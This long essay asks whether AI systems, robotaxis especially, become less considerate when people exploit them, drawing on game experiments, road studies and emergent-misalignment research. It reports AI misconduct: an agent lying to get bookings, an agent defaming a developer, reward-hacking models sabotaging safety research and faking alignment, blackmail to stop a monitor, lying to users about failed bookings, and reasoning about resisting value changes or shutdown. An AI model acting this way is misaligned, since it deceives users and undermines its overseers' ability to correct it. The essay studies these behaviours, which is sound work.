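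The example also assumes that people answer pushiness with pushiness. In the push-or-wait example above, drivers instead gave way more often once they knew that the car would push. If people react like that, a pushier car meets gentler drivers, and the next version learns to be gentler too. But the loop may never settle if people react abruptly. Suppose all drivers push when the cars push at fewer than half of merges and yield otherwise, and each new version copies the drivers. The cars will then alternate forever between always pushing and never pushing. This adapts an example by Perdomo and colleagues to traffic.

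*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common when somebody acts on a prediction only once it passes a threshold. The push-or-wait car has such a threshold, a particular value of p at which it switches from waiting to pushing.

It is doubtful how far the theorem applies to real systems, because it requires a loss with a single valley in the parameters, which large neural networks generally don't have. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that settling is not guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. The lack of a guarantee doesn't imply escalation. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gets a similar result without the single-valley requirement by making a different assumption about how the data respond.

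The assumption that the same model always produces the same data fits traffic less well, because drivers remember how robotaxis have behaved. After a year with pushy robotaxis, drivers will probably not treat a polite version as they did before, so restoring the old software might not restore the old behavior.

### Changing whom the machine meets

In the loop described so far, changes in people are a side effect of the AI's learning. But those changes can also raise the AI's score. Suppose a robotaxi company trains its cars on star ratings from passengers but not from cyclists. Half the passengers are patient, and give a courteous car 5 stars and a pushy one 2. The other half are in a hurry, and give a courteous car 3 and a pushy one 5. The courteous car averages 4.0 and the pushy one 3.5, so training favors courtesy. But if the patient passengers give up on the pushy car and take the bus,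 its average rises to 5.0, even though no passenger has changed their mind about either car.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system's own behaviour changes the data it receives. The change can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. It is a problem when the system scores better by changing its users, but its makers only wanted it to serve those users better.

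In the taxi example, a learner that optimizes only for this week's ratings will stay courteous, because the benefit of losing patient customers comes later. Krueger and colleagues would say that the incentive is present but hidden from the learner. They mainly found that changing the training method can reveal it, even if the reward stays the same.

Researchers tested whether agents would use their influence over their own future when they were set up to ignore it. In the test, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting always earns it half a point more in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. The agents were set up to count only the current reward, so they should always have defected. Ordinary reinforcement learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many agents side by side and regularly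 replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many of the agents now cooperated with their future selves. This was a concern because it meant they were using the influence that the researchers had tried to make them ignore.

A simulated news recommender showed a similar effect. With the outer loop, it became accurate sooner and changed its users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change people, it can't show how strong the effect is in real life. The extra change in users' interests appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that better learners may be more prone to causing it.

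Companies also run outer loops. A taxi firm might try five versions of its software in five districts for six months and keep the one with the best ratings. That version could have won because its patient passengers stopped riding and no longer rated it, even if no version planned this.

### Notes that outlast an encounter

An AI agent's behaviour can also change permanently without any change to its parameters. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent's state as its parameters plus a lasting store of notes and instructions, either of which can be updated after a task. Such a store lets the agent carry what it learned in one conversation into the next.

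Imagine an agent that books restaurant tables. When a restaurant says it is full, the agent claims that its client is a food critic and gets a table. It saves a note that mentioning a critic works when someone refuses. A month later, it tries to get the client an earlier hospital appointment. The receptionist refuses, and the agent retrieves the note because the situations are similar. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes this process, in which agents save successful episodes, retrieve them by similarity and end up applying a local trick as a general strategy.

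*SEABench* (2026) notes that agents may drift without being attacked, just by trying to succeed at their tasks or satisfy users' feedback. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), one coding agent's rate of refusing harmful instructions fell by 45% after the agent accumulated strategies from earlier work, even though its parameters did not change. The paper also found that a few specific incidents can trigger bad behaviour, whereas harm from retraining builds up gradually.

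Agents can also write down conclusions about their own goals. Subramani and colleagues discuss value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. An agent that is supposed to be both considerate and punctual will repeatedly find that it can't be both. It might decide that punctuality comes first and save that decision. If many copies of the agent share a memory store, they all inherit the decision.

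In February 2026, a software agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code, as Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Its anonymous operator had been switching it between several companies' models, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Any lasting character it had must therefore have been partly in its files and set-up rather than in one model's parameters. But this single attack is poor evidence that the agent's character had drifted, since it may have been just as combative on its first day.

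### Would a kind machine keep itself kind?

Some researchers have suggested that an AI's good character would decay even without any of these pressures. In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal compared an aligned AI to a warm pot in a cold room. There are many more ways to be misaligned than aligned, so a long series of more or less random changes should lead away from alignment. But they also point out that developers will correct any fault they can see, so the changes would have to produce misalignment that stays hidden, which is also a very specific condition. They think the hypothesis is probably false for today's language model agents. If they are right, random changes alone are unlikely to turn an AI's character bad, and some pressure would have to push it that way.

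The best-known argument that a machine would resist such a push comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A system that chooses actions by their consequences will also judge a change to its goals by the consequences, using the goals it has now. In his *AGI-08 Talk* about the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If somebody gave it the goal of burning them, it would spend its future destroying what it currently values, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. By the same reasoning, an AI that cares about people would try to avoid learning to care less, because it would expect to treat them worse afterwards.

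This assumes a good deal about how the system stores its values. The system must have goals it can inspect, which is why Omohundro thinks advanced systems would write theirs down explicitly as a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. It must also be able to foresee how learning will change those goals, and have some control over its own training. A robotaxi's network has none of this, as far as anyone outside the company can tell. Engineers control its retraining.

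Even for a system that met these conditions, the argument would apply to bad values as well as good ones. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that an agent with most values would act to prevent further updates to them, and that an agent that learns on the job has plenty of opportunities to steer what it learns. If exploitation had already made such an agent a little colder, it would resist its engineers' attempts to reverse the change.

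Omohundro also lists exceptions, and one of them fits Deroy's forecast well. An agent in conflict with others may benefit from adopting the goal of taking revenge on anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms the agent too, because others who know about this goal will leave it alone. So a benevolent machine that people keep exploiting could have a benevolent reason to become vindictive, because it can't help anybody while it is stuck. The car on the one-lane bridge deterred bullies in the same way, except that its designers gave it the rule. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a system may accept altered goals if the alternative, such as being shut down, is worse by its own standards. A courteous car about to be replaced by a ruthless one might accept becoming slightly less courteous.

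### Learning that drivers are rude without caring less about them

A simpler objection to the fourth view is that bad experiences should change an AI's beliefs but not its values. A nurse can learn which patients are likely to lash out and still look after them properly. A capable AI should be able to do the same. Schwarting and colleagues' planner does so by design, because it uses separate numbers for its estimate of a driver's selfishness and its own concern for others.

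In a single large network trained end to end, however, beliefs and values may depend on the same parameters, and training changes whatever improves the score. The push-or-wait example shows how this could go wrong. In the town where drivers let it in, the benevolent car pushes only if the other driver is more than 89% likely to yield, so it waits when the driver is 87% likely to yield.

Suppose engineers retrain this car with a reward that leaves out courtesy. Pushing in then earns more above a threshold of 85%, so training will teach the car to push in front of the 87% driver. The network could learn to do this by overestimating the driver, at 90% say, or by losing its courtesy, and the reward at this merge is the same either way. But if the engineers also train the car's predictions against what drivers really did, the estimate will stay near 87%, and the car will have to lose its courtesy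 instead. Making the car's beliefs more accurate would then make its values more likely to change.

The remedy in this example is to put courtesy into the reward or keep it in a part of the planner that training can't alter. So the objection is sound for a system whose designers have kept beliefs and values apart. It is weaker for a network that learned consideration for others from examples and then trains on a reward that ignores it, because its beliefs and values may not be separate.

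### Does a driving planner have a character to change?

A change of whole character is most plausible in language models, because they have learned from human writing what callous, vain or vengeful people are like, and further training could select one of those characters. A planner that has only ever processed roads and vehicles has no representation of a vengeful person, and its only output is a path for the car. Being exploited by human drivers could make the planner less considerate in all its driving, which would matter to pedestrians, but could not make it lie to its owner or sabotage a rival.

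A planner might have something like a character within traffic. Human drivers who tailgate probably also tend to roll through stop signs, and a network that has learned from thousands of drivers may have learned that these habits go together. If so, teaching it to leave smaller gaps could make it drive more like those drivers in other ways, including ways that were never rewarded. This is speculative, but engineers could test it by retraining a planner on merges alone and checking whether it starts to roll through stop signs.

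The distinction between cars and chatbots would also weaken if a company built its driving software on a model that had learned from human text, because the software could then have learned about road rage from novels as well as from driving data.

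## Do people exploit cooperative machines?

Deroy's forecast begins with people taking advantage of a machine because they expect it to cooperate. The best evidence that they do is still the 2021 study, in which nearly 2,000 people played games for small sums of money. The evidence from roads is more limited, and some of it shows no difference between how people treat self-driving cars and human-driven ones.

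### Trusting the machine and taking its money

Earlier experiments had shown people cooperating less with machines than with each other, and Karpus and colleagues wanted to know why. People might hold back because they distrust machines, or they might expect a machine to cooperate and take advantage of it. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers recorded what players did and asked what they expected their partner to do. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Each game lasted one round, and players knew whether their anonymous partner was a human or an AI.

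The Trust game separates the two explanations best. The first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player then chooses between a fair split, with 70 points each, and a selfish one, with 100 for the second player and nothing for the first. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust can't explain a selfish choice. Among second players, 75% of the 73 who faced a human chose the fair split, compared with 34% of the 77 who faced an AI.

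| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

In every game, players expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a human. They cooperated less with the AI only where they could gain by doing so. First players in the Trust game had nothing to gain from refusing to cooperate with a partner they expected to cooperate, and they treated humans and AIs alike.

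The Stag Hunt tested whether people like to beat machines. Two players who cooperate get 100 points each. A player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Someone who betrays a cooperative partner gets 50 points less than by cooperating, but finishes ahead of the partner. Few players did this to either kind of partner, and the difference between the cooperation rates, 86% and 80%, could easily be chance. People seem to have exploited the AI for the money rather than to beat it.

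The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are much weaker than the one for the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With stricter two-sided tests, the differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken would both have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that people exploit an AI is therefore strongest when the AI has already committed itself. In traffic, the second player in the Trust game is like a driver who sees that a robotaxi has already slowed down, while two drivers who reach a merge together are in a game more like Chicken.

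In four further experiments, with 422 people playing Trust and 214 playing Chicken, the researchers changed how they described the AI. They told half the players that it earned money for an institution, and told the other half nothing about how it reasoned. Players still exploited the AI in Trust. In Chicken, more people cooperated than in the earlier experiments. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general, perhaps because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

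The ninth experiment used a new game called Reciprocity. In the Trust game, the first player may cooperate out of self-interest, hoping for 70 points instead of 30, and people may feel free to exploit a partner like that. In Reciprocity, the first player can stop the game or continue. If it continues, the second player can take a safe payoff or hand the decision back. Handing it back is an act of kindness, because it risks the safe payoff with no chance of a larger one. If the second player hands it back, the first player chooses between two stars each and four stars for themselves, with each star worth 50 cents.

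Of the 49 people who received this kindness from a human, 43% shared the stars, compared with 22% of the 51 who received it from an AI. Those who kept everything also reported feeling much less guilty when their partner was an AI. But 57% of players kept everything even when their partner was human, so people also treat each other this way, though less often than they do machines.

### Japan and the United States

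Nearly everything in the 2021 study depends on what one group of online workers thought acceptable. In their 2025 study, Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared their choices with those of the 604 people who had played the same games in the United States. The instructions were the same apart from the translation, and the players in Japan received similar payments, at two yen a point.

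| Cooperated with | Japan: human | Japan: AI | United States: human | United States: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Japanese players who exploited an AI also felt guiltier about it than Americans did. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Americans who exploited a human averaged 1.5. Guilt may have held the Japanese players back, but the researchers stress that they found only a correlation.

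The data are too weak to support the paper's claim that exploitation was absent in Japan. Japanese second players still cooperated 10 percentage points less with an AI than with a human. If the true effect is that size, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. It is safer to conclude that people in Japan exploited the AI less than Americans did in the Trust game. The comparison between the countries was inconclusive for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

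Even that conclusion undermines the idea that exploitation is inevitable, and the difference between countries could matter to a machine that learns from its payoffs. A first player in the Trust game gets 30 points by stopping. Continuing brings 70 if the second player shares and nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice when more than about 43% of second players share. An AI that always continued would average 24 points with Americans, 34% of whom shared, and 39 with Japanese players, 56% of whom shared. A machine that learned only from its own points would learn to stop cooperating with the Americans and keep cooperating with the Japanese players. The samples are small, so the true American rate could be close to the threshold, but the forecast could well be right in one country and wrong in another.

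Karpus and colleagues expect driverless taxis to catch on in Tokyo before New York if people behave in traffic as they do in these games. They also cite a British experiment that found exploitation, and a report that people in China consider it more acceptable to mistreat an automated car than a human-driven one.

### Smaller gaps in front of self-driving cars

Exploitation on the road should be easiest to see in front of a self-driving car, where people can rely on it to brake. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses recordings that Waymo released to researchers to compare 706 times human drivers cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 times they cut in front of another human driver in the same traffic. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven cars. Drivers left less than 10 metres in 68% of the cut-ins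 in front of a Waymo and 52% of those in front of a human driver.

Drivers also cut in front of Waymos at higher speeds, 52 km/h compared with 38 km/h in front of human drivers. At those speeds, a car covers the typical gap in about half a second in front of a Waymo and nine tenths of a second in front of a human driver. But the difference in speed could mean that the two groups of cut-ins happened on different kinds of road. The difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared cut-ins at matching speeds, though it is small, roughly a fifth of the normal variation between cut-ins.

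The recordings can't show why drivers came closer. They may have trusted the Waymo to brake, which would be exploitation, but some may not have noticed what kind of car it was. A cautious car may also leave openings that human drivers would have closed. The totals don't show that people cut in front of Waymos more often, because there were many more human-driven cars to cut in front of. Waymo first released the dataset in 2021, so many of the encounters probably took place before its cars became more assertive.

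A Dutch road test avoided some of these problems by changing only how the car looked. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), the same professional driver drove the same Toyota Prius past 18 men on a quiet road. On some runs, the car had a fake lidar sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. Each man waited in his own car and lowered his hand at the last moment he would still pull out in front of the Prius. The men accepted smaller gaps when they thought the Prius was driving itself.

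Halfway through the self-driving runs, about half of the men read that the car avoided risks and could predict what other road users would do. They then accepted even smaller gaps. When they overtook the car, they returned to its lane 1.3 seconds ahead of it, compared with 1.7 seconds on the self-driving runs before anyone had read a description. Reading that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings had no measurable effect on the other men. The first group's behavior fits a warning in the 2021 study that people may exploit AI more readily if companies and lawmakers advertise it as benevolent.

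Soni and colleagues found no difference in how closely the men followed the car, how long they took to overtake it or how much room they left beside it. Differences appeared only when a participant was in front of the Prius, or imagined being there, and the Prius would have had to keep the two cars apart, as one would expect if people were exploiting it. However, participants in the gap test only lowered a hand and never pulled out, so they took no risk. All the participants were men, and most worked in science, technology or engineering. The three earlier field tests that the researchers list were even smaller, with nine or ten drivers each, and looked only at how people follow an automated car.

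Other studies found little or no effect. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles...*, tested whether drivers treat a self-driving car differently when they can recognise it. According to a summary by Nordhoff and colleagues, recognising the car made no difference to the gaps in traffic that drivers accepted, whatever the car's driving style.

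In Britain, the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) ran a pilot study for a driverless car project in Greenwich. Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don’t ‘bully’ autonomous vehicles* (2017) reported that most drivers did not change their behaviour and judged each gap by whether it was safe. TRL says that a few felt more confident about pulling out in front of the automated car. It calls its conclusions tentative because the pilot was exploratory, and it suggests that most drivers then knew too little about such cars to treat them differently. The result is therefore weak evidence of how drivers would behave in a city where people have watched robotaxis for years.

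### What people in robotaxi cities say they do

For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in US cities with driverless cars. Ten talked about people taking advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or stepping into their path. "It is very easy to cut them off. They will stop," one said. Another described waiting until the last second and then stepping off the kerb. A cyclist had ridden very slowly to see how robotaxis from the company Cruise would react, and one slowed down too until it stopped.

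More people described deferring to the cars than taking advantage of them. Nineteen said they were more cautious around the cars, 17 waited for them to pass and 15 slowed down to keep their distance. One interviewee stopped on a dark street because a car with nobody in it was approaching. The same person can be in several of these groups, and may well be cautious on foot but pushy when driving.

Another 14 interviewees talked about resisting the cars. This category includes protests and attacks, but also criticizing the cars on social media and taking another route to avoid them, so the figure isn't a count of people who obstruct robotaxis. Such hostility also differs from exploitation, because someone who attacks a robotaxi isn't taking advantage of its cooperative driving to get home sooner.

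The interviews show that exploitation happens on real streets, which the games could not show. They don't show how common it is, because Nordhoff and colleagues counted how many people mentioned each kind of behaviour, not how often it occurred. Seven of the interviewees were recruited through an online forum about self-driving cars and two more through those people's contacts, so they may be unusually keen to test a robotaxi.

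Studies that ask people to imagine meeting a self-driving car are an even poorer guide, because people may misjudge what they would do. Nordhoff and colleagues cite some that suggest people are ready to bully the cars, and others in which people expected to behave much as they do now, only more carefully. Research on pedestrians is also mixed, with some crossing in shorter gaps in front of a self-driving car and others waiting until it has stopped.

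### When a crash is no longer possible

Drivers might also become less considerate because of technology in their own cars. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, paired 300 people to drive small robot cars over the internet. The two players in each pair drove towards each other along a real single-lane track. A player who swerved off the track to let the other pass lost 75% of their speed. Each of the ten rounds paid a bonus of up to $1.50 that shrank with every second, so taking turns giving way was the best way to share the money fairly.

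Some pairs drove without assistance. Others had cars that braked automatically before a collision, swerved automatically at the last moment, or did both. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you". The table leaves out the pairs whose cars both braked and swerved automatically.

| Assistance | Rounds in which one driver gave way (no messages) | Rounds with turn-taking (no messages) | Rounds with turn-taking (messages) |
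|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Automatic braking gave people time to work out who should go first, and they gave way more often. With automatic steering, almost everyone drove straight ahead and left the swerving to the machine. In a further test, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering, then five without it. They did not give way noticeably more often once it was off, although five rounds may have been too few for the habit to return.

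This experiment suggests why people might exploit self-driving cars, though it doesn't show them doing so, because no participant faced one. Automatic steering removed the head-on crash from a game of Chicken, so driving straight ahead was never the worse choice. A driver who is sure that a robotaxi will brake is in much the same position. Automatic braking had a milder effect, probably because it stopped both cars, whereas a robotaxi that brakes alone lets the other driver through first.

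Among pairs who could send messages, those with automatic steering earned an average of 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those without assistance. They had less reason to take turns because both players could get past without doing so. But people who no longer give way to each other may not give way to a robotaxi either. A car that learned from such traffic could meet less courtesy even if people treated it no worse than they treated other drivers.

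### From games to traffic

The players in the 2021 games had little money to gain, but drivers usually gain little by cutting in, too. In the Trust game, a selfish second player made an extra 60 cents. A driver who gets ahead of a robotaxi may save only a few seconds. The bigger difference is that nobody in the games could get hurt. Fear of a crash should discourage people from cutting in, but less so if they are confident that the other car will brake. Physical danger could therefore reduce pushy driving overall and still widen the difference between how people treat human drivers and robotaxis.

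A single anonymous round is a fairly good model of two strangers meeting in a large city, except that strangers on a road can sound their horns and glare. Karpus and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot give anyone an angry look, which may give human drivers another advantage over it. People might exploit a robotaxi less if it carried a passenger. The AI's points in the main experiments benefited nobody, and other research has found that people share more with a computer when its earnings go to a human. But players still exploited the AI in the Trust game when the 2021 researchers told them it earned money for an institution. A visible passenger who is late for work may arouse more sympathy than an institution.

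*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up experiment, found that more realistic settings led players to communicate more and return favours more often. When the cars also had automatic steering, its effect outweighed that of realism. So people may be less selfish on the road than simple games suggest, but a machine that reliably prevents crashes could remove that difference.

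Novelty could affect the results in either direction. People may test a robotaxi for fun in its first month and then lose interest, or they may need months to discover how readily it gives way. In the Dutch test, men who had followed the self-driving car before overtaking it pulled back in closer to it with each encounter. Those who overtook it without first slowing down showed no such trend. The test involved only ten short runs in one morning or afternoon, so it can't show what happens over years.

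People also have to know that a car is driving itself. The Dutch researchers had told their participants what to look for. People in robotaxi cities hardly seem to need such instructions, since 50 of the 52 people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed mentioned recognising the cars by their sensors. A privately owned self-driving car with hidden sensors would be harder to recognise.

In LMU Munich's announcement of the 2021 study, Deroy predicts that if nobody lets self-driving cars in, they will "create their own traffic jams on the side". That depends mainly on how long other drivers delay them, but none of these road studies measured how much longer a considerate car has to wait than a human driver at the same junction. Most players in the one-lane bridge experiment held up the simulated car, but it had no human-driven car for comparison. A driver who cuts in two metres closer reduces a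 Waymo's safety margin but may delay it by less than a second. Even if every driver in a city did this, the city's robotaxis might not get stuck.

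## Does learning toughness in one setting spread to others?

If drivers cut in often enough, a self-driving car might learn to hold its ground at merges. This would be the change in disposition that Deroy forecast only if the car also started to hurry pedestrians at crossings and crowd cyclists at junctions. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether toughness spreads this way in a driving system, and nearly all the direct evidence comes from language models.

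### What carries over to a car

Language models and driving networks both learn by adjusting parameters that they use in many situations, so an adjustment that improves the score in one situation can change behaviour in another. The change probably takes a different form in driving networks than in language models, because it depends on what the network learned earlier.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) looked for the source of the hostility that narrow training can bring out in language models. In four openly available models, such training strengthened internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text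 linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

A planner trained only on traffic wasn't trained on such stories, so a language model's rate of malicious answers can't be converted into a rate of rude merges. Driving software built on a language model would be a closer match, and *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends this research to agents that process images as well as text.

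The experiments also differ from traffic because most of them train a model to do something no decent assistant would do, such as giving dangerous advice, whereas a car that takes its turn does nothing wrong. They are therefore a better guide to what might happen if a car learned to drive aggressively than if it learned to drive assertively.

### Insecure code and bad car advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, by training it further on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each request was answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When narrow training makes a model behave badly in general, it is called emergent misalignment.

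*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in the controls, where Betley and colleagues used secure code or examples that presented the insecure code as educational. In the educational version, the model still learned to write insecure code, but with an acceptable reason. This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that being firm with obvious queue-jumpers should do little harm to a machine's character.

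Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight other fields, including law, health and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

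The researchers also got the effect with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how an exploited machine would learn. The model had no bad answers to copy, but its score went up when its advice was wrong. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy". But the researchers deliberately rewarded bad advice, whereas a company that rewards progress in traffic may reward some harm by accident.

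Two of their other results suggest the effect is weaker outside the laboratory. When the bad examples came from people rather than another model, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. And 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. A fleet that retrains on a mix of ordinary driving and contested merges might lose its bad habits in the same way.

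*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes training that comes closer to teaching toughness itself. The Dark Triad is psychologists' name for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Models fine-tuned only on answers to personality questionnaires developed antisocial patterns of behaviour like those of people with these traits. The answers included no instructions to deceive or harm anyone, and the models also scored higher on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training data. However, this training wasn't very narrow, because a personality questionnaire covers a person's whole outlook, while closing a gap at one ramp reveals much less about a driver's character.

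### How much of the effect is real

Even harmless training seems able to change a model's behavior in other settings. *Position* (2026), a critique of the field, describes fine-tuning models on odd but harmless preferences. With aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, and with scatological ones, 47 of 1,039 (4.5%). An earlier experiment with insecure code had produced 4.0%. Models may associate any strange taste with a strange character, or any unusual training may slightly disrupt a model's behavior. In either case, to tell whether learning toughness had made a car ruder, researchers would need to compare it with a car that had learned something equally unusual but kind.

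The results can also depend on trivial details of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to undo the effect of the risky advice so thoroughly that the second round of it did nothing. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. They also found that the misaligned models were hardly any more willing to help with openly harmful requests, so the change affected only some kinds of behaviour.

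Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the spread as broad but uneven. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after the narrow training from its internal activity on those questions beforehand. The effect of training therefore seems to depend partly on what the model was already like, so two companies' cars might react differently to the same year of bad treatment.

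A single score is misleading when behaviour changes unevenly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of behaviour separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which behaviours changed. A low overall rate can hide a large shift in one of them. Similarly, a car could keep a good average for courtesy while becoming much less considerate towards cyclists.

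### Learning to cheat

A car that human drivers exploit would probably learn by trial and error what gets it through traffic, rather than learning from a file of bad examples. The closest research is on reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during realistic training. The models went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their trainers' aims.

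In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) obtained a similar result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. The model became more misaligned only in the training runs where it learned to cheat. In one misalignment test, the model acted as a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. In another, it could use blackmail to block the launch of a monitoring system.

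As with the educational code, the reason given for the behaviour mattered. Models trained under instructions that said cheating was acceptable still cheated, but in other settings they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. But a replication by the UK AI Security Institute did not find this benefit. How far the behaviour spreads also varies between studies. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

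Pushing into a gap isn't cheating if the engineers want the car to get through. A car would come closer to cheating if it learned to time its push so that the other driver braked just gently enough for the car to avoid a discourtesy penalty, because it would score well on courtesy without being courteous. If the coding results apply to cars at all, this kind of lesson is the most likely to spread.

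### Users teach machines to please

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of the public turning a machine nasty. Microsoft put it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Users had deliberately provoked this, and some of the worst messages were their own words, which they had told Tay to repeat. Tay shows how quickly a machine can copy hostility, but it isn't an example of a machine becoming hostile because people took advantage of its good nature.

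Learning from users' approval tends to have a different result. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book travel, but the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they rated it more highly when it did.

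When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to recognise them from their background information, and it treated everyone else properly. This counts against the strongest form of the fourth view, since a learner that can tell situations apart may apply a bad lesson only to the people who reward it. Similarly, a car might be tough only with the kind of driver who taught it to be. But it could just as easily learn to target timid drivers, if pushing works on them.

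OpenAI encountered a milder problem with real users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

Someone who exploits a machine usually gets what they wanted and has no reason to complain. A customer who talks a chatbot into an undeserved refund may give it five stars, and training on those ratings will make the chatbot easier to exploit. *Your Agent May Misevolve* gives an example of a service agent that came to associate refunds with good feedback and began offering them to customers who hadn't asked, which is the opposite of what Deroy forecast.

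A robotaxi differs from a chatbot because its passengers rate it, not the drivers who cut in. It could therefore learn to please its passengers at everyone else's expense, which a bystander might call hostility.

### How language models react to a betrayal

Repeated games test more directly how a machine responds to bad treatment. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The result was the same with different wordings and with payoffs in points, dollars or coins.

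Selfishness explains this behavior about as well as vindictiveness does. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. When they instead said that the partner sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round three. One sentence changed how it responded to the same defection, so its refusal to cooperate again was hardly a fixed trait.

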